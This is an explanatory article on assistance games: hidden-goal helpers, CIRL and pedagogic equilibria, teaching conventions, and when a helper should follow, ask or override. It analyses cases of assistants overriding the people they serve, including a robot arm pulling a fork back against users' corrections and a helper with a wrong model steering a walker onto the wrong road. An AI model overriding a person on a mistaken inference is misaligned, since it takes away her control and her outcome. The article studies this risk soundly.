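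$$\text{flour: } \tfrac{4}{7}\times 4 - \tfrac{3}{7}\times 4 \approx 0.57, \qquad \text{water: } \tfrac{3}{7}\times 3 \approx 1.29.$$

So the helper boils water, even though bread is the most likely dish. If her next move raises its belief in bread to 80 percent, flour becomes the better choice, saving an expected 2.4 steps compared with 0.6 for boiling water.

To estimate her habits, Fern and colleagues start with a guess that she is Boltzmann-rational, give the guess the weight of a chosen number of imaginary observations, and then add real ones. Suppose the guess gives the window route a 10 percent chance when she bakes, and counts as ten observations. If she then takes that route in eight of ten real baking sessions, the estimate rises to (1 + 8)/20, or 45 percent. The helper can keep this tally because it finds out what she was making once the dish is done. It can't learn the list of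 possible dishes this way, so somebody has to supply it. The tally also assumes that her habits don't change, and *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) found that a helper that ignores a person's learning can do worse than no helper.

### Why the exact problem is hard

The scoring rule is a shortcut. Fern and colleagues prove that the exact problem, deciding whether any helper policy can reach a given expected reward in a limited number of steps, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest of these, and computer scientists don't expect a fast method for any of them. The result holds even in a kitchen where every action has a certain outcome, which is surprising because such certainty makes the general POMDP problem easier, only NP-complete.

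The proof turns a puzzle known to be hard into an assistance problem. In the puzzle, two players take turns setting variables to true or false, and a list of clauses defines which combinations are acceptable. The question is whether the second player can make every clause true whatever the first one does. In the assistance version, each clause is a possible goal. The principal secretly picks one and sets her variables by tossing a coin. The helper sets the others and earns a reward of 1 if her clause is true. Her moves reveal nothing about which clause she picked, so the helper can be certain of its reward only if it can make all of them true against every run of coin tosses. An expected reward of 1 is therefore possible exactly when the second player can win the puzzle. A predictable kitchen doesn't make the problem easier, because the uncertainty comes from her policy.

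Few cooks behave like this. Fern and colleagues call such cases "pathological", because the assistant can learn practically nothing about the cook's goal from her actions until it is too late to use the information. In most kitchens, it can learn a lot from her first few moves.

### Help she can ignore

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, define a narrower *helper-action* model, in which simple rules come with guarantees. Each of her actions has a matching helper action, such as opening the door she is about to open. If the offer suits her goal, she accepts it and gains a bonus of 1. Otherwise, she carries on as she would have anyway and loses nothing. The model assumes that she can manage well enough alone, that she notices and uses good help, and that bad help never hurts her.

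The exact problem is still PSPACE-complete, though the proof now needs an environment with some chance in it. But a *myopic* policy, one that looks no further than the next offer, does well. It keeps a list $C(H)$ of the goals that fit everything she has done so far, and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their starting odds:

$$\hat\pi(s,H) = \arg\max_a\; I_G\big(C(H)\cap G(s,a)\big)$$

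Here $H$ is the history so far, and $G(s,a)$ is the set of goals for which she would find action $a$ acceptable in state $s$.

The policy's *regret* is the reward it misses compared with a helper that knows her goal, which here is the number of offers she turns down. Each refusal at least halves the probability still on the list. If the offer suited half of it or more, the refusal rules all of that out. If it suited less than half, then whatever she did instead suits no more than the offer did, because the policy had picked the most widely acceptable action. After $n$ refusals, the goals left on the list have a combined starting probability of at most $2^{-n}$. Her true goal $g$ is always among them, so $n$ can't exceed $\log_2 (1/I_G(g))$. Averaging over goals gives

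$$\text{expected regret} \;\le\; \sum_g I_G(g)\log_2\frac{1}{I_G(g)},$$

which is the *entropy* of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the helper is at the start.

The logarithm has base 2 because refusals halve the list. With eight equally likely goals the bound is $\log_2 8 = 3$, so she refuses at most three offers, however long the task. If one goal has a probability of 93 percent and the other seven have 1 percent each, the bound on the average number of refusals drops to about 0.56. A helper that doesn't know the odds can treat all eight goals as equally likely and still be refused at most three times. Fern and Tadepalli also construct a case where every helper has an expected regret of at least half the logarithm, or 1.5 refusals with eight goals, so no method can do much better in general.

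The guarantee depends on her never doing anything she would consider wrong for her goal. If a cook reaches for the wrong jar once, the assistant could permanently rule out the dish she is actually making. "No cost" refers only to physical effort. She takes no extra steps if the assistant opens the wrong door, but she still has to read a wrong suggestion on a screen.

### Three tests

Fern and colleagues tried the approach on two computer games, played by 12 computer science graduate students. In the first, the player crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch something such as wood, food or gold. Each square has four doors, which shut again after one step, and the assistant tries to open the right one before she does. In the second, the cooking game with eight recipes, the assistant can take several actions in a row and the player can't simply ignore them, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

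The experiments compared two methods of estimating the value of an action. In the door game, one method kept updating its model of the player, while the other kept its initial model. In the cooking game, both methods used the initial model, and the one that performed better simulated the player finishing the task alone after each possible action.

| Game | Method | Fewest actions alone | Actions with the assistant | Average saving |
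|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Updated model, simulated finish | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doors | Starting model | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Cooking | Starting model, simulated finish | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Cooking | Starting model | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

The baseline is the number of actions a perfect player would need alone, so the savings are, if anything, understated. In the door game, an assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25 percent, and one given the goal would have saved 78 percent. The players always had to open the first door themselves. The saving was still about half when they took roundabout routes, and they said in a survey afterwards that they liked the assistant's tolerance of this. But the program assigned the goals in the door game, so its list of possible goals was bound to be complete.

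Searching further ahead added little. With simulated players, it raised the saving in the door game from 54 to 62 percent, but increased the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the cooking game, it made no significant difference.

The third test used 810 real requests to open or save a file in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The assistant recommended three folders and revised them after each click. Simulated users took a recommendation if it shortened their path and otherwise navigated perfectly. The Windows default needed about 2.6 clicks per request. An older predictor, which had no model of the user's goals and responses, needed 1.37. It made one set of recommendations and considered only previously used folders and their parents. Letting it revise its recommendations reduced the clicks to 1.34, and letting it consider every folder instead reduced them to 1.32. The hidden-goal model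 did both and needed 1.23, 10 percent fewer than the older predictor. Most of the improvement over the Windows default therefore came from the older predictor.

### Helping before the goal is clear

In *shared control*, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while software adds movements of its own. Many such systems predict which object she wants and help only once the prediction is confident enough. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out that the software can often help before then. If a cup and a block are both on the far side of the table, moving the arm forward helps with either.

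They use a hidden-goal model too, and assume that she ignores what the robot might do. The software works with costs, so lower is better. With $b$ for its belief, $x$ for the position of the arm and $V_g^{\pi_R}(x)$ for the expected cost if her goal is $g$ and the helper follows policy $\pi_R$, the exact problem and the approximation are

$$V^*(b) = \min_{\pi_R}\, \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[V_g^{\pi_R}(x)\big], \qquad V^{\text{HS}}(b) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\min_{\pi_R} V_g^{\pi_R}(x)\Big] \;\le\; V^*(b).$$

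In the exact version, the helper must use one policy for all the possible goals until the evidence distinguishes them. The approximation uses the best policy for each goal and averages the results, as though the helper would learn her goal right after its next move. This method is called *hindsight optimisation*, or QMDP, and the scoring rule in the kitchen example uses the same idea. The approximation is quick to compute, so the arm can adjust 50 times a second.

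The drawback is that the helper never acts in order to learn her goal. Asking "Bread or soup?" changes nothing in the kitchen and takes some effort, so it scores worse than waiting, whichever dish she wants. Yet if the helper in the example could ask and still have time for its one action, it would save an average of 3.57 steps instead of 1.29, minus the effort of asking. Javdani and colleagues argue that this matters little in shared control, because the user is working the joystick anyway and each push is evidence of her goal. To gather more evidence, the software would have to move the arm to a spot where her next push would best distinguish her possible goals, which could frustrate her.

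The software also has to infer her goal from her joystick movements alone. If it used the arm's movements as evidence, it would move the arm towards the most likely object, treat that movement as a sign that she wanted the object, and become more certain without any new information from her.

In their first user study, ten people with experience in robotics used both hindsight optimisation and a method that waited to predict the goal to pick up three objects. They were faster with hindsight optimisation (p = 0.006) and used the joystick less (p = 0.021), but felt less in control. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the method that waits) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), where 4 was neutral, although with ten people this was not statistically significant. One participant wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

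The second study gave 23 people a harder task: lining up a fork with one of three bites of food, using a joystick that controlled only two directions of movement at a time. The method that waits gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, and by then people had done most of the hard work of turning the fork. With hindsight optimisation, the whole task took an average of 18.5 seconds. People succeeded more often with it, and this time they also liked it more. Eight of the 22 people in the analysis never had to switch the joystick to another set of directions.

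Full automation was faster still, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Hindsight optimisation also overrode people when its estimate of the food's position was slightly off. It kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while they tried to correct it.

In the third study, 28 people tied ribbons on four boxes while a robot stamped the boxes. Of the 26 people in the analysis, 12 saw a collision when the robot worked in a fixed order, and 8 saw one when it predicted their next box and then committed to a choice. None saw one when the robot used hindsight optimisation, which kept adjusting to what they did. Hindsight optimisation was slower, taking 65.9 seconds compared with 58.6 for the fixed order and 60.6 for the robot that committed. People's ratings depended on whether they had seen a collision, and the method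 made no detectable difference beyond that.

The studies also cast doubt on the assumption that users ignore the robot. In the first, some people learned to let the arm do most of the moving and nudged it only to show which object they wanted. In the second, many barely touched the joystick until the fork was over the plate. The software updates its belief about the user's goal only when they push the joystick, so it got no information from their waiting. It could still help, because the early movements were useful whichever bite they wanted.

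### Learning from an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning also treats her behaviour as fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that many of its algorithms amount to estimating a hidden state, the reward parameter θ, when the person follows a fixed "expert" policy. Under this policy, she does whatever earns her the most reward, as if the robot weren't there. The robot watches her, forms a belief about θ, and later acts alone.

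In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere from 0 to 1. She can make two items, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. An expert who prefers staples makes two staples. If the robot began by treating every θ as equally likely, it can now infer only that θ is below one half, so its average estimate of θ is one quarter. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 on average, while 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

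Her two staples are consistent with any θ below one half, which is the ambiguity that Ng and Russell pointed out. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the various algorithms as different principles for resolving this ambiguity. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. The hidden-goal helper has the same kind of belief about dishes.

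But the distribution can't recover information that the demonstration leaves out. An expert who only slightly prefers staples makes the same two staples as one who has no use for paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an expert can sometimes do better by giving up a little reward to show the robot how strong her preference is.

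## Treating her as a partner who can teach

A person who gives up a little reward to show a robot what she wants is choosing her policy with the robot in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore leave her policy open and look for the best pair of policies, one for her and one for the robot.

### The game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game is a tuple:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

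$S$ is the set of states, which both players can see. $A^H$ contains her actions and $A^R$ the robot's. $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, given the current state $s$ and both actions. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward for one step if her parameter is θ. $P_0$ is the starting probability distribution over states and parameters, which both players know. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

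Play begins with a random draw of a state and a θ. She sees θ and the robot doesn't. At every step they both look at the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The robot's policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, and hers can depend on all of that and on θ. An optimal pair maximises

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big].$$

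Most of this has a counterpart in the hidden-goal model. The important change is that the model no longer takes her policy π as given. Her best action now depends on both its effect on the kitchen and what the robot will conclude from it. She teaches only as far as this gets her more of what she wants, and the robot learns for the same reason, so nobody has to add a bonus for teaching or learning.

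The definition assumes that she knows θ from the start and that it never changes. In a 2021 podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked Hadfield-Menell how realistic this was, and Hadfield-Menell answered that it depends on what θ stands for. She probably knows θ if it stands for how she feels today, but then it won't stay fixed. If it stands for what would be good for her overall, it may stay fixed, but she may not know it.

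### Why the robot only has to remember its belief

Planning for two players who know different things is usually very hard, because each has to keep track of what the other may have seen and what the other believes about her. The general problem is NEXP-complete, and the known methods take doubly exponential time.

A CIRL game is easier to solve because the only private information is her objective. The robot sees nothing that she doesn't, so she can work out what it believes, and neither of them needs beliefs about beliefs.

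The proof uses a coordinator who sees everything except θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives her a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". She applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies in this way, and the two players can reproduce any coordinator by each simulating it. The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP with $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states. In a POMDP, the current belief is enough to act optimally, and here the only uncertain part of the state is θ. So some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, the robot's belief about θ and, in her case, θ itself, which means the robot doesn't need to remember how it reached that belief.

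But that belief is harder to compute than it was in the hidden-goal model. The meaning of a reach for the flour depends on what she would have done if she had wanted something else, and that now depends on how she expects the robot to respond.

The coordinator also has many rules to choose from. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking game in which each player can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing at each step. With two recipes there are 4² = 16 rules for her and 4 actions for the robot, or 64 combinations per step. With six recipes there are 16,384. The paper's method reduces this number by using the fact that each of the robot's plans already specifies how it would respond to each of her actions. When evaluating a plan, the planner can therefore calculate her best action for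 each recipe directly and ignore every other rule, which leaves only the robot's 4 actions to compare. The method also works if she is Boltzmann-rational rather than perfectly rational, provided that the values behind her choices take the robot's future behaviour into account.

In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) reports that with three recipes and two ingredients, the standard method took 395 seconds and the improved one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory. The improved one solved a game with six recipes in a third of a second, though even that game is very small.

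In the solutions, the cook sometimes communicates by waiting. A sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat, and soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. If the cook wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, which only soup needs. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste a turn if she were alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup, whereas preparing something might have confused it. In simulations with three ingredients, pairs that followed these solutions always made the right dish. When the cook acted as if she were alone and the robot assumed she would, the pair made the wrong dish up to half the time as the number of recipes grew.

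### Paperclips and staples

The office-supplies example is small enough to solve by hand. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts with every value of θ equally likely. She makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

The robot moves last and learns nothing more, so it should act as if θ equalled the average of its belief, $\bar\theta$. Its options are then worth $90\bar\theta$ for paperclips, $90(1-\bar\theta)$ for staples and 50 for the mixture. The mixture is best when $\bar\theta$ is between 4/9 and 5/9.

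Suppose first that the robot assumes she is an expert acting alone, who makes one of each only when θ is exactly one half. The robot's best response to that policy gives her three possible totals:

| She makes | The robot's average θ | The robot makes | Total value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1/4 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 1/2 | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 3/4 | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

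She can see this table too. One of each beats two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92. It beats two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, which means θ < 51/92. Her best response is therefore to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554.

At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. An expert acting alone makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, and the total value is 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If she gives up the 0.02 and makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each and the total value is 51.

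The robot now has to reinterpret her choices. Two staples indicate that θ is below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, and two paperclips indicate an average of about 0.78. One of each indicates that θ is in the middle band, with an average of one half. The robot's best response to each choice is the same as before, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Hadfield-Menell calls such a pair of policies a *pedagogic equilibrium*.

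Here, however, teaching raises the total, averaged over all values of θ, only from the expert's 69 to 69.27, or 0.4 percent. Even a robot that knew θ from the start would raise it only to 69.28, so her one small signal provides nearly all of the possible gain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude that if teaching benefits users, experienced users will teach, and a system designed for expert demonstrations will receive teaching instead. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell mentioned people who avoid clicking on a recommendation they would enjoy because they don't want to see more like it.

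### A demonstration that covers more ground

The gain from teaching was much larger in a navigation experiment. A person steers a robot around a grid, starting from the middle, for the first half of the time. The robot then starts from a random square and collects reward by itself. The reward on each square depends on its distance from a handful of landmarks, whose positions both players know. θ sets how good or bad each landmark is.

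The robot uses a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. It adds up how much time the path spends near each landmark, written $\phi(\tau)$ for a path τ, and looks for a θ that would produce similar totals. An expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where the best spot is and little else. The teaching policy instead chooses the path

$$\tau^H = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \phi(\tau)^\top\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

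The first term is the reward she collects on the way. In the second term, $\phi_\theta$ is the set of totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her θ, so the term penalises paths that would mislead the robot. The number η sets the balance between the two terms. In the illustrated example, the map has two good areas, and the teacher visits both.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two policies on 500 randomly drawn reward parameters in each condition, once with three landmarks and once with ten. The thesis gives the robot's average regret, meaning the value it missed compared with a robot that knew θ:

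| | Expert demonstration | Teaching demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Three landmarks | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Ten landmarks | 16.1 | 4.3 |

The robot's inference didn't account for teaching. It treated both kinds of path as coming from a roughly optimal driver, and the teacher exploited that. A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot assumed she was, and she taught best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise. The robot learns nothing from her path if it assumes she drives at random. If it assumes she drives perfectly, many different values of θ would lead to the same path, so she can't show it which one is hers.

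No people took part. A program with an exact model of how the robot learned computed the teaching paths, so the figures measure the possible gain from good teaching, but not how much of it an ordinary user would get.

### When she teaches and the robot knows it

The robot in the navigation experiment was a literal reader with a clever teacher. A robot that knows she is teaching can do better still. Her side of this is *pedagogic* reasoning, in which she chooses actions partly for what they will tell the robot. The robot's side is *pragmatic* reasoning, in which it interprets her actions as chosen for that purpose. The two could go on reasoning about each other indefinitely, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stop after four levels:

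- **H0, the solitary builder,** pursues her goal as if the robot weren't there.
- **R1, the literal robot,** assumes that she is H0 and updates its belief accordingly, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does.
- **H2, the teaching builder,** chooses her action by predicting how R1 would respond to it.
- **R3, the pragmatic robot,** assumes that she is H2.

In their example, two blocks are already stacked. She places a third and the robot places the fourth. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each block scores $+1$ if correct and $-1$ if wrong. Suppose she wants the low shape, and the robot initially assigns it probability $b$.

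A solitary builder who wants the low shape always puts her block at the side. One who wants the tall shape has two equally good moves and puts it there half the time. When the literal robot sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{low}\mid\text{side}) = \frac{b\cdot 1}{b\cdot 1+(1-b)\cdot\tfrac12}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This is an upper bound, because it assumes a perfectly rational builder. If $b$ is below one third, the robot's belief in the low shape stays below one half after her move. With $b$ = 1/4, her move raises that belief only to 40 percent, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, she signals the tall shape outright and the robot finishes it by adding a block at the side, so she gets the wrong shape either way.

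The teaching builder makes a different calculation. She expects the literal robot to choose better actions more often, but not always. With $b$ = 1/4 and a rationality parameter of 1 for the robot, her two moves have these expected scores:

| She wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The low shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A builder who wanted the tall shape used to be indifferent between the two moves. Now she prefers the top, because that leaves no doubt about which shape she wants and makes the robot more likely to respond correctly. So a perfectly rational teacher puts her block at the side only if she wants the low shape. This one round of best responses removes the ceiling, because the pragmatic robot accounts for her strategy. When it sees a block at the side, it becomes certain of the low shape, however unlikely it thought that shape before,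 and places its own block at the side too.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the pragmatic robot corrigible because, from any starting belief, she has a move that makes it build what she wants. But this result requires her to choose her moves very carefully. If her rationality parameter is also set to 1, the same formulas leave the pragmatic robot only 40 percent sure of the low shape, no better than the most the literal robot can reach. With a parameter of 5, the pragmatic robot is about 85 percent sure.

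The code also depends on her imagining a robot that makes mistakes. If she expected the literal robot to respond perfectly, she would expect it to complete the tall shape after either move, and she would have no reason to prefer one to the other. The code comes from a difference between the scores of her two moves, which shrinks as the imagined robot gets more reliable. With a rationality parameter of 10, the difference is less than 0.04 points, whichever shape she wants. A perfectly rational builder would still act on it, but a person would probably not notice it.

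Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in *action-separable* games, a single round of best responses produces an optimal pair of policies for a game of any length. In these games, the teaching builder's best moves for each goal are best for no other goal, and she loses nothing by using them. If the robot responds correctly, the two score as much as they would have if the robot had known her goal from the start. The time needed to check whether a game qualifies and find the code grows only in proportion to the product of the number of goals, the number of her actions and the number of the robot's actions.

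The conditions exclude many games. Each goal needs its own move, so a kitchen with eight possible dishes needs at least eight distinguishable first moves. The paperclips game also fails the conditions, because she has only three moves for infinitely many values of θ and because signalling can slightly reduce her reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work any games in which one move has to serve several goals. They tested the method by calculating results for the block example, without human builders.

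### What the two can learn together

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask what happens if the pair can't work out their policies in advance and have to learn them by playing. In their version she has a new preference in every round. She sees it and acts. The assistant sees only her action, responds, and then both receive a reward between 0 and 1. After $T$ rounds, their *assistance regret* is

$$R_T^{\alpha}=\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{t},\pi_A^{t};\theta_t).$$

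The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, and the second is what the two actually earned. The fraction α is the share of the best pair's reward that they have to match. With α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give methods whose regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets her announce a change of policy through a string of actions, the rate improves to $\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 rounds, leaving out the other factors, this lowers the bound on regret per round from 0.1 to 0.01.

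The fraction comes from diminishing returns. Once the assistant has a good response to one of her signals, each further signal and response adds less than it would have at the start. Efficient methods for problems of this type can guarantee 63 percent of the best result.

They prove that no efficient method can guarantee more by translating a known hard problem into an assistance game. Suppose a cook can only ring a bell or knock, and the assistant can respond by bringing one of many trays of ingredients. Each tray suits certain dishes. With two signals, the assistant will use at most two trays, so the pair does best by choosing the two that together cover the most dishes. With $k$ signals this becomes the *maximum coverage* problem, choosing $k$ sets that together contain as many items as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard.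 An efficient learning method with a better guarantee would therefore give a fast randomised solution to problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

Choosing what her signals should mean is hard even when she shares the assistant's aims and makes no mistakes. But the result concerns the worst case, and a particular kitchen may be much easier. An assistant could also meet the guarantee and still leave her worse off, for example by delivering 63 percent of the best pair's reward when she could earn 80 percent without help.

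The guarantees also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins, so they don't cover preferences that respond to the help. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, then with three preferences and two signals every learning method loses at least a sixth of a point per round, however long play continues. The adversary can force this loss because the person and the assistant have to make their random choices separately, so they can't switch codes at the same moment.

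### The problem of agreeing on a code

An optimal pair of policies works because each player follows a policy that fits the other's. But a designer can program only the robot, not the woman in the kitchen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair in their original paper as the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before she learned θ. They call programming both players to follow such a policy "clearly infeasible in reality".

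The thesis gives a sharper version of the objection. Suppose a person guides a robot across a grid to a target. The robot may later encounter lava, which she is equally likely to love or hate, but the grid where she demonstrates has none. Two routes to the target are equally good. If she picks one at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is a pedagogic equilibrium, but a poor one. In a better equilibrium, she goes left if she loves lava and right if she hates it. The reverse code is equally good. If she uses one code and the robot assumes the other, it will enter the lava only when she hates it.

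*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) illustrates the same problem with a game in which two players earn a reward by choosing the same lever. Several levers give equal rewards and nothing distinguishes them, so two programs trained separately can each learn a perfect policy and still choose different levers when paired.

Richer communication makes this worse. Filan noted that if the person has a keyboard, one equilibrium is for her to type out her whole reward function and then do nothing more. Hadfield-Menell agreed that such codes can carry enormous amounts of information, but said they were very brittle, because a small mismatch could make the robot minimise what she wants. The designer has replaced the problem of specifying her preferences with what he called a "preference specification specification problem". A robot that treats her behaviour only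 as an attempt to get what she wants learns less, but her mistakes do limited damage.

One reply is that the players may not need to agree on a code in advance if an obvious one is available. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare their code to a *Schelling point*, a solution that people settle on because it stands out, such as noon as a time to meet. Both players can derive the same code from how someone would build alone. This is better than an arbitrary code, but she still has to reason to the depth the robot expects, and about a noisy imagined robot. In games where nothing stands out, designers can train a program not to rely on arbitrary labels. This method, called *other-play*, improved a program's results with human partners in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

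The two could also develop a code through practice. In the method of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, she rarely changes her policy and the assistant adapts quickly. For each of her actions, the assistant records how well its responses have scored, and it needs almost no other information about the game. This division of labour is attractive, but she has to run a planning algorithm for both of them, and the assistant has to see its score after every round. *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022) starts from the opposite situation. A person steering a robot arm knows that she wants the notepad and not the marker, but she doesn't know the robot's convention, so she doesn't know the most efficient way to tell it.

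The most convincing reply is to use signals that are also useful actions. Preparing tomatoes shows the robot that she wants soup and also helps make it. Hadfield-Menell tested this by pairing simulated cooks with robots trained on different assumptions about them. When the cook taught, the pair made the right dish more than 90 percent of the time on average, even if she made random errors. When she cooked as if alone, the figure was about 70 percent without errors and 40 percent with them. So teaching helped even when the robot's model of the cook was somewhat wrong. The lava code lacks this protection against a wrong model, because her choice of route is useful to her only as a signal.

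Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue further that a pragmatic robot gives her more control whether or not its model of her is accurate, because it responds more strongly to what she does. But it also responds more strongly to moves she didn't mean as signals. If she wants the tall shape and happens to put her block at the side, the pragmatic robot will build the low one.

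## When to follow, ask or override

A helper that acts on what it infers about a person can help her a lot, but it can harm her if the inference is wrong. So it has to weigh how likely its guess is to be right against how bad each mistake would be for her.

### The closed road

The three models lead to different choices in the following example, which uses invented numbers. A woman with a heavy bag is walking up the north road, and her helper knows that the road is closed further on. With probability $p$ she is going to the station, which is beyond the closure. Otherwise she is going to the post office, which is before it. The helper can carry her bag, tell her about the closure, or steer her onto the south road, which leads to the station. The table shows how much better or worse off each action leaves her, compared with no help.

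| | If she wants the station | If she wants the post office | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow:** carry her bag | +1 | +1 | $1$ |
| **Tell** her about the closure | 10 − 1 = +9 | 1 − 1 = 0 | $9p$ |
| **Override:** steer her to the south road | +10 | −20 | $30p-20$ |

Telling her reduces the reward by 1 because it interrupts her, and then she chooses. If she wants the station, she takes the south road. If she wants the post office, she walks on and the helper carries her bag.

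The person plans to walk up the north road, so the fixed-plan helper carries the bag to make the walk easier, even if she is almost certainly heading for a barrier.

The goal-inferring helper compares the three averages. Telling is better than following when $9p > 1$, which means $p$ is above 1/9. Overriding is better than telling when $30p - 20 > 9p$, which means $p$ is above 20/21, or about 95 percent. Between those two values, the helper tells her. The range is wide because an interruption is a minor problem compared with a missed train or a pointless detour.

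Suppose the evidence supports $p = 0.6$, but the helper has a false model of her habits and estimates $p = 0.97$. It calculates that overriding is worth 9.1 and telling her is worth 8.73, so it steers her to the south road. At $p = 0.6$, overriding is actually worth −2 on average, following is worth 1 and telling her is worth 5.4. The helper has given up 7.4 for an apparent gain of 0.37. The fixed-plan helper, which infers nothing about where she is going, would have served her better.

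In an assistance game she can act to inform the helper. Say the two have a convention that she taps her watch if she wants the station, which costs her 0.5. If she taps, the helper steers her to the south road and she ends up with 9.5. If she doesn't, it carries her bag. With $p = 0.6$ the pair earns

$$0.6 \times 9.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 6.1.$$

This is better than telling her, partly because the signal reduces the pair's reward only when she wants the station, whereas the helper's announcement reduces it by 1 wherever she is going. But if she doesn't know the convention, she never taps her watch. The helper then assumes she wants the post office and carries her bag towards the barrier, so the pair's reward is only 1.

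The helper can protect her against this by allowing for the chance that she doesn't know the convention. If it puts that chance above 1/12, the station is still more than 1/9 likely after she stays silent, so it should tell her about the closure anyway.

### What a question is worth

Decision theorists have a standard measure for choices like these, the *value of information*, which dates from the 1960s. It is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to assistants built on language models. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$, a belief $b$ about what the user wants and a utility $U(\theta,a)$ for taking action $a$ when she wants θ, the value is

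$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_y P(y\mid q,b)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b_y}[U(\theta,a)]\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}[U(\theta,a)].$$

Here $b_y$ is the belief after hearing answer $y$. The first term is the expected value if the assistant picks its action after hearing the answer, and the second is the expected value if it acts now. The assistant should ask when the difference is greater than the penalty for asking.

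On the closed road, finding out where she is going is worth $9p$ when $p$ is below 0.7 and $21(1-p)$ when it is above. The value peaks at 6.3 when $p = 0.7$, where following and overriding are equally good. The helper is most uncertain about her destination at $p = 0.5$, but the answer is worth only 4.5 there. So an assistant that asks about whatever it is least sure of can miss more useful questions.

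The two cut-off points on the closed road have a precedent in office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Below one cut-off it did nothing, between that and a higher one it asked her, and above the higher one it opened her calendar and filled in the appointment. The cut-offs depended on how good or bad each outcome would be for her, so they changed with the circumstances. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone busy with another task, so the program then required a higher probability before it acted. Similarly, if the woman's loss from a needless detour on the road were 2 instead of 20, the helper should override from $p = 2/3$.

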